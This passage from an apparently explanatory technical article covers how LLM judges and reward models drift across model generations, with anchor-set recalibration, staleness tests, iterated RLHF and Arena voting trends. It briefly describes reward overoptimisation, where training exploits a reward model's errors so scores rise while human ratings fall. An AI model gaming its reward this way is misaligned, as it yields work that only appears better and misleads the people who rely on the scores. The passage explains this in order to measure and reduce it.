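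The proposed monitor scores the same 20 essays with both versions of the judge and tests whether the average difference is zero. It had at least an 86% chance of detecting the shift for four of the five replacements, the exception being the 19-point change in Claude Opus. The difference between two versions varied from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so the average over 20 essays has a standard error of roughly 11 to 23 points. Noise of that size can easily hide a 19-point shift, and detecting it reliably took about 100 essays.

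Shifts on this scale can reverse most of a judge's decisions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked twenty models to review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, before the conference decided on them. They rated each paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and a 3 or 4 counted as a vote to accept. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 62% and Opus 5.5 voted to accept 10%. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash voted to accept 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 15%. In both comparisons, the newer model accepted no paper that the older one had rejected.

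Neither Opus version matched the human acceptance rate. On a smaller set of 24 papers, human reviewers voted to accept 31% of the time, Opus 4.6 82% and Opus 5.5 12%. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers widened the gap between them to 79 percentage points. The two versions agreed much more on rankings than on votes. On 57 papers, the percentiles they assigned had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.94 and 0.87 for two runs of the same version.

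To find where the change came from, Guo also removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had each version rate the remaining text. Averaged over the two raters, the acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower for reviews by Opus 5.5 than for reviews by Opus 4.6. After another model had rewritten all the reviews in neutral language, the newer version's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older version's listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the lists against 30 of the papers and found that the papers' text supported 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older version's. Much of the shift therefore came from the weaknesses the new judge identified, and adjusting the old scores cannot add weaknesses that the old judge missed.

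### Recalibrating old scores

When the order of the items is mostly intact, a developer can convert a judge's scores to the scale of the human labels. The simplest correction subtracts the judge's average gap on the anchors. A slightly fuller one also matches the spread:

recalibrated score = human average + (judge's score − judge's average) × (human spread / judge's spread)

The averages and standard deviations come from the anchors. If human scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the judge's scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the judge's 7 stays a 7 and its 5 becomes a 3.

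Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, recommend using this formula with a fixed set of 32 conversations rated by their own participants. They measured how far a judge's scores would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. The correction reduced this distance from 0.69 to 0.48. It didn't change the order of the conversations, so a judge that ranked them badly still did.

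They then applied the same correction to 200 phone-style conversations in which people booked or changed flights, some with AI agents and some with a human agent. The correction cut the average distance between the judges' distributions from 1.44 to 0.29. But no judge picked the agent that had done the task well more often than a rule that always chose the shorter conversation, which was right 65.0% of the time. Human raters matched their fellow raters' verdict 84.2% of the time. The judges were fairly small open models, and stronger ones may do better, but the result shows that putting judges on the same scale doesn't ensure that they measure what people care about.

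On Sunkavalli's essays, a judge's typical error against the human grade was 191 points before any correction. Subtracting the average gap between judge and human grades reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line to 100 anchors reduced it to 154. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 anchors, but most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about individual essays.

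This remaining error matters less for tracking an average than for grading a student. If Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5 as the judge, the same group of essays would score 133 points lower. Recalibrating both versions on 100 essays removed this false drop on average, and the error was within about 13 points either way in 95% of trials, so a real decline of 10 points between generations could still go unnoticed. Linking each judge directly to the human labels, rather than to its predecessor, keeps these errors from accumulating as judges are replaced.

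Studies disagree somewhat about how few anchors are enough. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that with fewer than about 40, the benefit of a straight-line correction was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Sunkavalli's figures for 10 essays are averages over 200 random draws, and any one set of 10 could be misleading. The same items helped more as examples in the judge's prompt, but a developer who uses them this way can no longer use them to test that judge.

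A single correction can work very well when judges differ only in leniency. *GIM* (2026) describes five judges that ranked models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996, but whose scores differed by up to 1.10 units on the log-odds scale used for Bradley–Terry scores, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 75%. After a fixed correction for each judge, any one of them could score a new model to within 0.13 units, on average, of the result from all five.

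Correcting the scores worked less well for Zhang and Yang's judges. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line on 24 anchors to convert old scores into new ones, then applied it to other proposals. For Qwen, the line overshot and left a slightly larger gap than before. For Gemma, the gap became more than thirteen times as large. The old Gemma had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8, which left too little variation to estimate the slope. Fitting the line on 80 ordinary proposals removed 81% of Qwen's average gap in the median trial, but only 25% of Gemma's. For both families, even a line fitted to all the ordinary proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores had changed.

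When a judge only has to make a selection, a separate cutoff for each version can replace recalibrated scores. Guo had each version accept its own top 30% of papers. The two Opus versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with their raw ratings. However, the cutoffs did not bring either version reliably closer to the human reviewers' ratings.

Some changes to a judge are too large for any correction. In one case from *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, three successive versions of a judging setup scored the same eight stored outputs and gave averages of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. Plotting those averages as one trend would show a large improvement even though the model hadn't changed. The paper recommends never pooling scores from different judge versions.

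### When anchors mislead

All these corrections assume that the judge shifts by the same amount on the anchors as on the answers being tracked. In Zhang and Yang's tests, correcting Gemma 4 by its anchor shift of 0.30 standard deviations would have been too large a correction, because the shift on ordinary proposals was only 0.11. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on ordinary proposals, so the correction would have been too small.

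Gemma's pattern suggests a reason. A judge that has become stricter on weak items and more lenient on strong ones can have almost any average shift, depending on the mix of items. Anchor sets include clearly good and clearly bad items to test whether the judge can tell them apart. A newer model may write few bad answers, so its answers are a different mix. If the old judge can still be run, scoring a sample of the new model's answers with both judges avoids the problem and needs no human labels.

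Averaging over topics can hide a change in the judge, just as it can hide drift in a model. Li pools anchors from all topics to detect general changes faster, and accepts that changes confined to one topic are harder to see. Separate anchors for each topic cost more but may be necessary. When Yang and colleagues compared judges on three sets of paired answers, a different judge ranked first on each set.

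Leaked anchors are also a danger, because a judge that has learned the human labels will reproduce them and its gap will shrink towards zero. Zhang and Yang asked each judge whether it recognised each proposal and checked the titles it gave. Qwen 3.6 correctly recognised 29% of the proposals and Qwen 3.5 recognised 12%. The two versions' scores differed by 0.155 standard deviations more on recognised proposals, but this is weak evidence that recognition caused the larger difference, because recognised proposals also tended to be older and better rated.

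Guo found more striking signs of memory. Given only the titles of 60 papers with known decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 and was right every time. Opus 4.6 voted to accept all 11 papers with known decisions that its reviews mentioned recognising, although its record on similar papers predicted about 5 acceptances. Checks for copied text can miss this. Sunkavalli asked eleven of the essay judges to continue test-set essays from their openings and found no sign that they had memorised the wording, but noted that this is a weak test.

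Guo's main defence against leaks was to use papers that had not yet received decisions when the models reviewed them. A developer can do something similar by collecting a small batch of new human labels for each new judge and comparing the judge's gap on these with its gap on the old anchors. If the gap is much smaller on the old anchors, a leak is one likely explanation.

The new batch also helps because the old anchors become outdated. They contain only answers from earlier model generations, and their labels may no longer match what raters would say now. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time and calculating a new baseline. The developer should also keep the original labels, because replacing them would erase any evidence that raters' judgments had changed.

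## Measuring how fast a reward model goes out of date

A frozen reward model can become less accurate with each model generation, because it learned from people's verdicts on older models' answers and now scores answers from newer ones. This loss of accuracy is called staleness. An anchor set shows whether a judge has changed, so it can't detect staleness in a frozen model, whose score for each anchor stays the same.

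In the earlier toy example, people prefer a tone of 4.5 out of 10. Suppose the labelled answers all have tones between 1 and 4, and the reward model's score can only be a straight-line function of tone. People prefer the more assertive answer in every labelled pair, so the reward model learns that more assertive is better and gets every pair right. Training then pushes the next generation towards higher tones. If that generation's tones are spread evenly between 3 and 6, the reward model is right on half the pairs, no better than chance. If they are spread between 5 and 8, it is wrong on all of them. A million more labels on the old answers wouldn't help, since the reward model already ranks those correctly.

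Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved a general version of this. Even with unlimited labels, the reward model that best fits human preferences on the old model's answers usually stops being the best fit for the current model's answers as soon as training changes the model. The proof assumes that the reward model can't reproduce human preferences exactly everywhere, which is true of any real reward model. In their small simulation, where each "answer" was a point on a plane, the reward model's accuracy on pairs from the current model fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

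Training also reinforces whatever the reward model overrates, so the model's scores can keep rising while human ratings level off or fall, as in the earlier toy cases. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

### Labelling fresh pairs

To measure staleness, a developer repeats a short test for each new generation:

1. Sample two answers from the current model to each of 500 prompts, using the settings that users get.
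2. Have people from the same rater pool, with the same instructions, choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Count how often the frozen reward model gives the higher score to the answer people chose.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the old held-out set.

The old set's prompts can serve again, which stops a change in the questions from looking like staleness. With separate pairs in the two sets, the 95% interval for the gap is

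gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p is the accuracy on each set and n the number of pairs in it. With 500 pairs in each set and accuracy near 75%, both fractions are 0.000375, the square root of their sum is 0.0274, and the interval is about ±5.4 points. If the reward model scores 77% on the old pairs and 71% on the fresh ones, its true loss is probably somewhere between 0.6 and 11.4 points. That is enough to say that accuracy has fallen but not to say whether the fall matters.

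| Pairs in each set | 95% interval on the gap | Loss the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±5.4 points | 7.7 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.7 points | 2.4 points |

The old set is paid for only once, so it makes sense to build it large. With 5,000 old pairs and 500 fresh ones, the interval narrows to ±4.0 points. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per preference, three votes on each of 500 fresh pairs cost at least $1,500 per generation.

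A single comparison can show whether a reward model has gone out of date, but measuring how fast this happens takes a series of them. If the developer tests the same frozen reward model on 500 pairs from each of five generations, a straight line fitted to the five accuracies estimates the loss per generation to within about 1.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a steady loss of 2 points per generation, which a comparison of two neighbouring generations would probably miss.

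The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to track the distribution of reward scores, disagreement among verifiers, and examples that combine an unusually high reward with weak independent support between tests. Tracking these signals takes very few resources and can suggest when a labelled test is due. They can't replace the test, because rewards may rise either when answers improve or when the model gets better at exploiting the reward model's errors.

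### Harder pairs or an outdated judge

Accuracy on fresh pairs can fall for reasons other than staleness. Two answers from a better model may be harder to tell apart, for people as well as for the reward model, as modern recordings were for listeners in the earlier speech study. People's judgments may also have changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account of the field, lists annotator drift, where labels change over time, as a separate source of error from the shift in a model's outputs, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Here, that means having current raters relabel a sample of the old pairs.

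Training a second reward model on fresh labels helps to separate these causes. If it does clearly better than the old one on the same fresh pairs, the pairs can't have been too hard to judge, and the old model was missing something it could have learned.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ran this kind of comparison with judges that write an explanation before choosing the better of two answers. They split nine models into two groups by age and strength. The four older or weaker models solved olympiad-style maths problems in 17–26% of attempts, and the five newer or stronger ones in 42–50%. Each model answered every question 20 times. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a model's style.

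Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned each of three open models as a judge in three ways: on correct explanations written by GPT-4o, on the contrast between GPT-4o's correct and incorrect explanations, and on both. They trained one version of each judge on the weak models' answers and another on the strong models' answers. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

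They define two measures. Write Acc_strong(J_weak) for the accuracy, on strong models' answers, of a judge trained on weak models' answers. Then

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

FutureProof is the gap from the fresh-pairs test, which uses one judge and two sets of answers. RefreshAdvantage compares two judges on one set of answers. The table gives results for the third way of training, on maths questions that no judge had seen. The last column shows the change for the same model before it was trained as a judge, calculated from the accuracies that Singh and colleagues report.

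| Judge | J_weak on weak answers | J_weak on strong answers | J_strong on strong answers | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | Untrained model, weak to strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | −3.2 | +4.0 | −3.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | −3.5 | +7.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.7 |

Across the nine combinations of model and training method on the maths questions, FutureProof ranged from −0.9 to −6.2 points and RefreshAdvantage from +0.3 to +7.6. The ranges were narrower on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 14 fields, at −0.1 to −1.8 for FutureProof and +1.3 to +4.4 for RefreshAdvantage. Each accuracy was measured on 2,500 pairs, so chance could explain several of the individual drops, but FutureProof was negative and RefreshAdvantage positive in all 15 combinations.

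Singh and colleagues conclude from the negative FutureProof values that judges generalise poorly to newer models. The last column makes that doubtful. The three untrained judges, which have no training pairs to go out of date, lost an average of 3.5 points on the maths questions when the answers came from stronger models, and the trained judges lost 3.6. Most of the drop probably comes from harder pairs, perhaps because a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing.

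RefreshAdvantage is better evidence of staleness because it compares both judges on the same pairs. It averaged 4.1 points on the maths questions. The judges trained on strong answers weren't better at everything, since they did about 1 point worse on average on the weak models' answers than the judges trained on those answers. A developer who measured only the gap between old and fresh pairs would have found a loss of roughly the right size here, but largely for the wrong reason.

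Updating an existing judge worked less well than training a new one. Singh and colleagues gave each maths judge trained on weak answers an extra round of training on strong ones, and report that this nearly removed the advantage of training a new judge for two of the three models. But in their results on unseen questions, the extra round recovered only 3.3 of a possible 7.0 points of accuracy for Llama, 0.7 of 4.4 for Mistral and none for Ministral.

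When its training included the contrast between correct and incorrect explanations, the 24-billion-parameter judge scored 5 to 10 points lower on unseen maths questions than on new answers to questions from its training set. So if the old held-out set shares prompts with the reward model's training data and the fresh set doesn't, the developer will see a large gap that newer models didn't cause.

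The labels in this study record whether an answer is correct, which doesn't change with time or taste. Labels based on human preferences for open-ended questions could go out of date faster or slower. The stronger models were often just larger, so the figures are a rough guide to the effect of moving from one real model generation to the next.

### Refreshing with new labels in every round

The obvious remedy for an out-of-date reward model is to retrain it on labelled answers from the current model, then continue training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when a developer does this repeatedly. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the three-step training described at the start.) In each of four rounds, the current model answered 1,000 instructions twice, a simulated rater chose the better answer in each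 pair, a small reward model learned from the choices, and the current model then trained against that reward model. The simulated rater was itself a reward model with 7 billion parameters, about 100 times as large as the smallest reward model trained on its choices.

In the first round, the model's true score, given by the simulated rater, fell below zero once training had moved the model far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, every method of retraining the reward model avoided this drop, as long as training restarted from the original model each time. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the rater's from round to round.

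Retraining worked best when it pooled the preference data from all rounds. Pooling beat both training on the latest round alone and training on a sample from all rounds that kept the dataset the same size, so much of the benefit seems to come from having more labels. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds, which needs no larger dataset, did little better than using the newest one, though with larger reward models some ways of combining them did nearly as well as pooling.

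For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method Wolf and colleagues tested. They also compared the full distributions of scores from the reward model and the simulated rater. In every round, retraining brought the two distributions closer together, but they separated again as training moved the language model away from the answers the reward model had learned from.

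The most reliable method also restarted from the original model in each round, so that no round inherited the previous round's mistakes, as successive generations often do. When each round continued from the last round's model, the model overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the weights of the earlier and later models gave steady improvement but did worse than restarting. Refreshing the reward model may therefore not undo earlier damage if the developer keeps training the same model.

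The simulated rater makes such experiments affordable, but it leaves out much of what makes human intent hard to track. It doesn't get tired or disagree with colleagues, and it applies the same standard in round four as in round one. It is also a learned reward model, so it can go out of date too. If the trained model finds an answer that the 7-billion-parameter rater over-rates, the experiment records an improvement, and no person checks it. The narrowing gap shows that a small reward model can learn to imitate a large one on a changing set of answers. Human labels are noisier, so real reward models may need more of them to get the same benefit. The models in the main experiments were also tiny by current standards. The one that learned from the rewards had 410 million parameters.

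### Giving old labels new weights

Fresh human labels are expensive, and Ackermann and colleagues tried to do without them. Their method retrains the reward model on the old labels but gives more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to write. For a pair of answers A and B to the same prompt,

weight = (current model's chance of writing A / old model's chance of writing A) × (the same ratio for B)

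If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times. This weight doesn't include people's preference between A and B, because that preference doesn't depend on which model wrote them. With enough labels, the reweighted reward model approaches the best fit for the current model's answers.

On a summarisation task, the method raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter model. A larger reward model again judged the summaries in place of people. The method also beat standard training, 70.4% to 57.0%, when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final verdicts.

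The weights may account for only part of the gain. Raw weights vary so much that a few pairs would dominate, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. After that, a pair that the current model is a million times likelier to write counts only about 1.4% more. They also changed the penalty that keeps training close to a reference model, so that it measures distance from the previous stage's model instead of the original. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so most of the gain came without the reweighting.

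A more basic limit of the method as a remedy for drift is that it can only reweight labels that people have already given. In the toy example, if the old model never wrote an answer with a tone above 4, no weighting of its labelled pairs can show that people dislike a tone of 8. Old labels also can't reflect later changes in what people want. The method also needs the old model's probability for every labelled answer, so a developer who has deleted that model can't use the method unless those probabilities were stored.

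### Refreshing a judge on its own verdicts

An even cheaper option is to have the judge label the fresh answers itself. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) tested this with models that both create and interpret images. Such a model can score its own pictures by how strongly it favors "yes" when asked whether a picture matches its prompt. Chen and Pan trained a generator on these scores, in one case with a frozen copy of the judge and in another with a judge that shared the generator's changing weights.

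Chen and Pan found that the frozen judge went out of date during the run. They measured the rank correlation between its scores on the generator's current pictures and those of an external panel of three existing programs that predict people's preferences between images. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Scores on two separate tests of how well pictures match their prompts also fell, by 7.6 and 3.0 points, so the disagreement wasn't only due to quirks of the panel.

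They also kept a fixed set of 300 prompts, each with one good and one bad picture, which worked like an anchor set. The frozen judge put the good picture first 81.2% of the time at every checkpoint, because neither the judge nor the set changed. A developer who watched only that set would have missed that the judge's agreement with the panel on new pictures was disappearing. With shared weights, the judge changed, and its accuracy on the fixed set fell to 63.0%.

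The pictures were coherent and varied, and they stayed within the normal range of what the original generator produced, but they no longer matched the request. For example, a prompt for a white truck produced a van. A filter that looks for strange outputs would have missed the problem.

Chen and Pan then trained the generator for five rounds of 2,000 steps, refreshing the judge between rounds. Each refresh updated the judge on the generator's current pictures, using the judge's own verdicts as labels, and then froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered to a peak of 0.50 after the first refresh, but it fell again within every round. The peak also dropped with each refresh, to 0.19 after the fourth. These figures are medians over three runs.

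Training fits a reward model's scores to the recorded preferences, which suggests why such refreshes fail. If the reward model generates those preferences in proportion to its predicted probabilities, its current scores are already the best fit. If the labels record only which response it scores higher in each pair, training makes it more confident in the same rankings. Neither kind of label contains information about where the reward model is wrong.

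Self-grading can help. The judge in *RecurSE* improved when it graded its own reasoning on a finer scale than yes or no, perhaps because the finer grades drew out knowledge it already had. But showing the gain required human-verified answers.

Adding a small number of external scores worked much better. Chen and Pan locked the judge after a short warm-up and had the external panel score about one picture in sixteen, choosing pictures that the changing judge rated suspiciously higher than the locked one did. On one of the two prompt-matching tests, the generator scored 0.495 before training, 0.449 after training with the locked judge alone, and 0.602 when the external scores were added. It reached 0.560 when a separate vision-language model scored every picture. A second, stronger generator went from 0.730 to 0.694 without external scores and to 0.792 with them.

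This experiment shows that the verdicts have to come from outside the loop, but not that the panel's three frozen models can stand in for people indefinitely. Those models also learned from older pictures and can go out of date.

### When to freeze and when to refresh

A judge that measures change between generations should stay frozen, because replacing it breaks the series, and its errors don't distort the comparison as long as they affect every generation equally. A reward model that supplies the training signal should stay frozen within a round of training, since Chen and Pan's shared judge got worse as the generator learned, but it needs testing before each new round.

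The test works best when a candidate replacement is trained on some of the fresh labels and compared with the old reward model on the rest.

| Old reward model on fresh pairs, against old pairs | Candidate on the same fresh pairs | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as accurate | No better | The reward model is still current | Keep it and test the next generation |
| Less accurate | No better | The pairs are harder, or people agree less about them | Keep it and re-estimate the human ceiling |
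| Less accurate | Clearly better | Staleness | Switch to the candidate |
| About as accurate | Clearly better | Staleness that easier pairs have hidden | Switch to the candidate |

A candidate trained on too few fresh labels may do no better simply because it is undertrained, so a poor result is weaker evidence than a good one. If the current raters also judge the old pairs differently, the developer has to decide whose standard to use before training on the new labels. Otherwise the refresh will carry the change in raters into the next generation unnoticed.

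Wolf and colleagues' results favour training the replacement on all the labels collected so far, unless the raters' standard has changed. They also suggest returning to an earlier model for the next round if the current one has already overoptimised. The old reward model is still worth keeping. Although Singh and colleagues' judges lost little accuracy on old answers when they learned from new ones, a refreshed reward model has its own severity, so both models need to score the same anchors before their scores can be compared.

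Labels from outside models can make the budget for training the candidate go further, as those from Chen and Pan's panel did. But the fresh test pairs need human judgments, because another company's model may share the reward model's errors or be out of date on the same answers.

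## Comparing old and new models by public vote

Fresh human judgments are expensive for developers to buy, but visitors to the Arena website provide them for free by voting. Arena began as a research project called Chatbot Arena and later became a company, known for a time as LMArena. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) put the total at more than 5.5 million votes on text models. The votes go back to 2023, and many of the models never changed, so the votes can show whether people's judgments of the same models have changed.

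### From votes to ratings

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation before voting for either model, a tie, or "both are bad". Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. It chooses which models to pair, and it shows new and leading models more often than others.

Arena then fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the votes. If one model leads another by Δ points, its expected score against it, counting a tie as half a win, is

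1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Only the gaps between ratings matter, so someone has to choose where the scale starts. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena gave Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from late 2023, a fixed score of 1,114 and rated every other model relative to it. A sample calculation in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source code for its leaderboards, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,124. The two scores can't be compared directly because the sample calculation starts its scale at a different point. A rating is therefore hard to interpret without the reference model and the date.

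The rating also discards the only absolute verdict visitors can give, "both are bad". Early rating code, which a user quotes in the forum post *Human level representation?*, gives each model half a win for either a tie or a "both are bad" vote. Two excellent answers can therefore affect the ratings in the same way as two useless ones.

The gap between the ratings of a model and its successor can understate how strongly voters prefer one to the other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were more lopsided than the ratings implied. The log-odds of a win were 1.37 times the predicted value, so a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. Different sizes of one generation showed a similar effect. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes,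 but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

Bakshi and colleagues attribute the effect to closely related models sharing most of their qualities, so people vote based on the few details that differ. The size of the effect depends on how one treats ties. The multiplier for versions fell to 1.21 when the analysis kept every tie, and it was 1.23 in a smaller set of votes from 2025, with a margin of error that included no effect. Still, a developer who wants to know whether people prefer generation 5 to generation 4 should have them vote on that pair rather than subtract one model's rating from the other's.

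### Changes to the method

Since July 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has recorded changes to how Arena filters votes and calculates ratings. Several of these changes affect comparisons between old and new ratings.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Stricter filters for repeated prompts and for prompts that ask a model to identify itself | Repeated prompts account for about 10% of votes and identity questions for under 4% |
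| 23 July 2025 | Battles count for less the more often they appear | Wider margins of error and more tied ranks |
| 17 September 2025 | Arena removes voters with anomalous patterns | Fewer arbitrary votes |
| 13 January 2026 | Arena applies its filters more consistently | Small changes in rank, larger changes in score for models with few votes |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from some ordinary chats begin to count | Longer and harder prompts |
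| 12 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 keeps only votes from 1 July onwards on four leaderboards | The same name now stands for a different set of votes |

The May 2026 change altered who votes on what. Arena had been turning a tenth of its ordinary chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. In these battles, visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using, so Arena added terms to the formula to correct for both biases. Arena uses only the votes from these sessions that pick a winner, so mixing them with the older battles would by itself lower the share of "both are bad" votes.

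Comparing two copies of the leaderboard saved a year apart is therefore a poor way to measure drift. Recalculating the whole series from the raw votes with one version of the code would be better, but outsiders can do this only for the fraction of votes that Arena releases.

Arena keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles, and their old votes still count toward the scores. Its policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows it to retire a model when a more recent one in the same series exists, and gives two dated versions of GPT-4o as an example. This is sensible for a website that wants to show visitors good models, but it removes the older model from battles when a drift measurement needs to compare it with its successor.

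### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

A rating only compares models with each other, so it can't show whether people are satisfied. Suppose a voter chooses "both are bad" unless at least one answer meets some standard. If that standard rises, the voter will choose "both are bad" more often, even if they would still prefer the same answer in every pair. Measuring the standard requires absolute judgments of models that haven't changed.

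Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used votes from Arena's public log, cast from May 2023 to 14 August 2024. They kept only votes comparing two frozen models, which are either dated versions that a developer publishes as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or models with downloadable weights. They excluded 23 model names that could refer to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

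They fitted a simple equation to these votes:

chance of "both are bad" = a constant for the pair + β × months since May 2023

The constant accounts for how good the two models are, so β reflects only how verdicts on the same pair change. The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), and "both are bad" made up 17.1% of votes on average. By August 2024, voters were 17.8 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair than in May 2023.

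Most pairs were compared for only a few months, so this long rise comes from joining many short, overlapping periods. Fourteen pairs allow a check without an equation, because each received at least 50 votes both between May and October 2023 and between February and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all 14 pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, which fell by 1.62 points a month, while ties barely changed. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of the study's votes, the stronger model's share of votes for a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval includes changes of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the 7.4 months of data, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points.

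Relative verdicts were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, and from December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below. Votes in those early months were few and covered a small set of models, so the fall is hard to interpret. Relative verdicts held steady in the best-measured period, but this doesn't establish that they always do.

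Ratings can also change while preferences stay the same, if the formula counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the votes on a pair of models are close to the study's averages, with 64% decisive, 19% ties and 17% "both are bad". If the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes, its score is 60.7%, a lead of 75 rating points. If 14 percentage points of the votes then move from decisive to "both are bad" and the two-thirds split holds, the score drops to 58.3% and the lead to 58 rating points, though neither the models nor the voters' preferences between them have changed. Fitting the ratings to decisive votes alone avoids this.

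### Prompts, servers, page design and voters

Something other than the voters' standards could have produced the rise. Chen and colleagues tested the main alternative explanations by repeating the analysis on parts of the data or with additional controls.

| Possible cause | Test | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Control for language, difficulty tags and type of conversation | 1.57 |
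| Harder prompts | Only easy, single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies run the models | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Changes in how companies run the models | Only models with downloadable weights | 2.12 |
| Changes in how companies run the models | Only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the voting page | Compare votes only between one major change and the next | 2.61 |
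| Changes to the voting page | Compare votes only between any change and the next | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Follow the same voters for a month or more | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Same voter and same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

The log contains no text, so the evidence on prompts is incomplete. The difficulty tags come from a language model that labelled every prompt by the same criteria. Among a subset of prompts that recurred often, the closest available substitute for repeating a question, the rise was 1.61 points a month with a standard error of 0.96, too uncertain to exclude zero. Chen and colleagues also calculated that unrecorded differences between prompts would have to be 2.7 to 36 times as strong as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend, depending on how much of the variation in votes they assumed prompts could explain.

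A frozen model can still behave differently if the company running it changes the system prompt (its standing instructions) or the limit on answer length. Answers from gpt-4-0125-preview became about 4% shorter each month, and those from Llama 3 70B about 6% longer. Only 8 of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked passed their test for stable length, but the rise also appeared among those 8.

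The tests of the voting page relied on the public history of its code, which shows 56 changes, 11 of them major. The share of "both are bad" votes shifted by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the major changes, and by the same amount at 36 dates not close to any of them. Rejections increased sharply during a late surge in traffic in August 2024, but excluding that week still left a rise of 1.56 points a month.

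Voter turnover can't account for the trend if the same people became harsher. The test covered 24,508 voter codes, each tracked for at least a month. Arena derives these codes from network addresses, so an office may share one and one person may have several. Newcomers became harsher too. For each month later that a voter arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Newcomers seem to have acquired the higher standard elsewhere.

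A likely reason is that people got used to better AI. Their standards probably rose slowly, since meeting a strong model in one battle didn't make a voter harsher in the next. However, the average rating of the models on Arena rose almost linearly with time (correlation 0.99), so the data can't separate the effect of better models from anything else that grew over those months. They also can't distinguish voters who demand more from voters who look more closely and notice more faults. Either change would lead voters to judge the same answer differently, which is what matters for drift.

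Arena's visitors chose to take part, so the rate may differ among other people. The data also end in August 2024, before the reasoning models that now lead the rankings came out.

### Correcting with other frozen pairs

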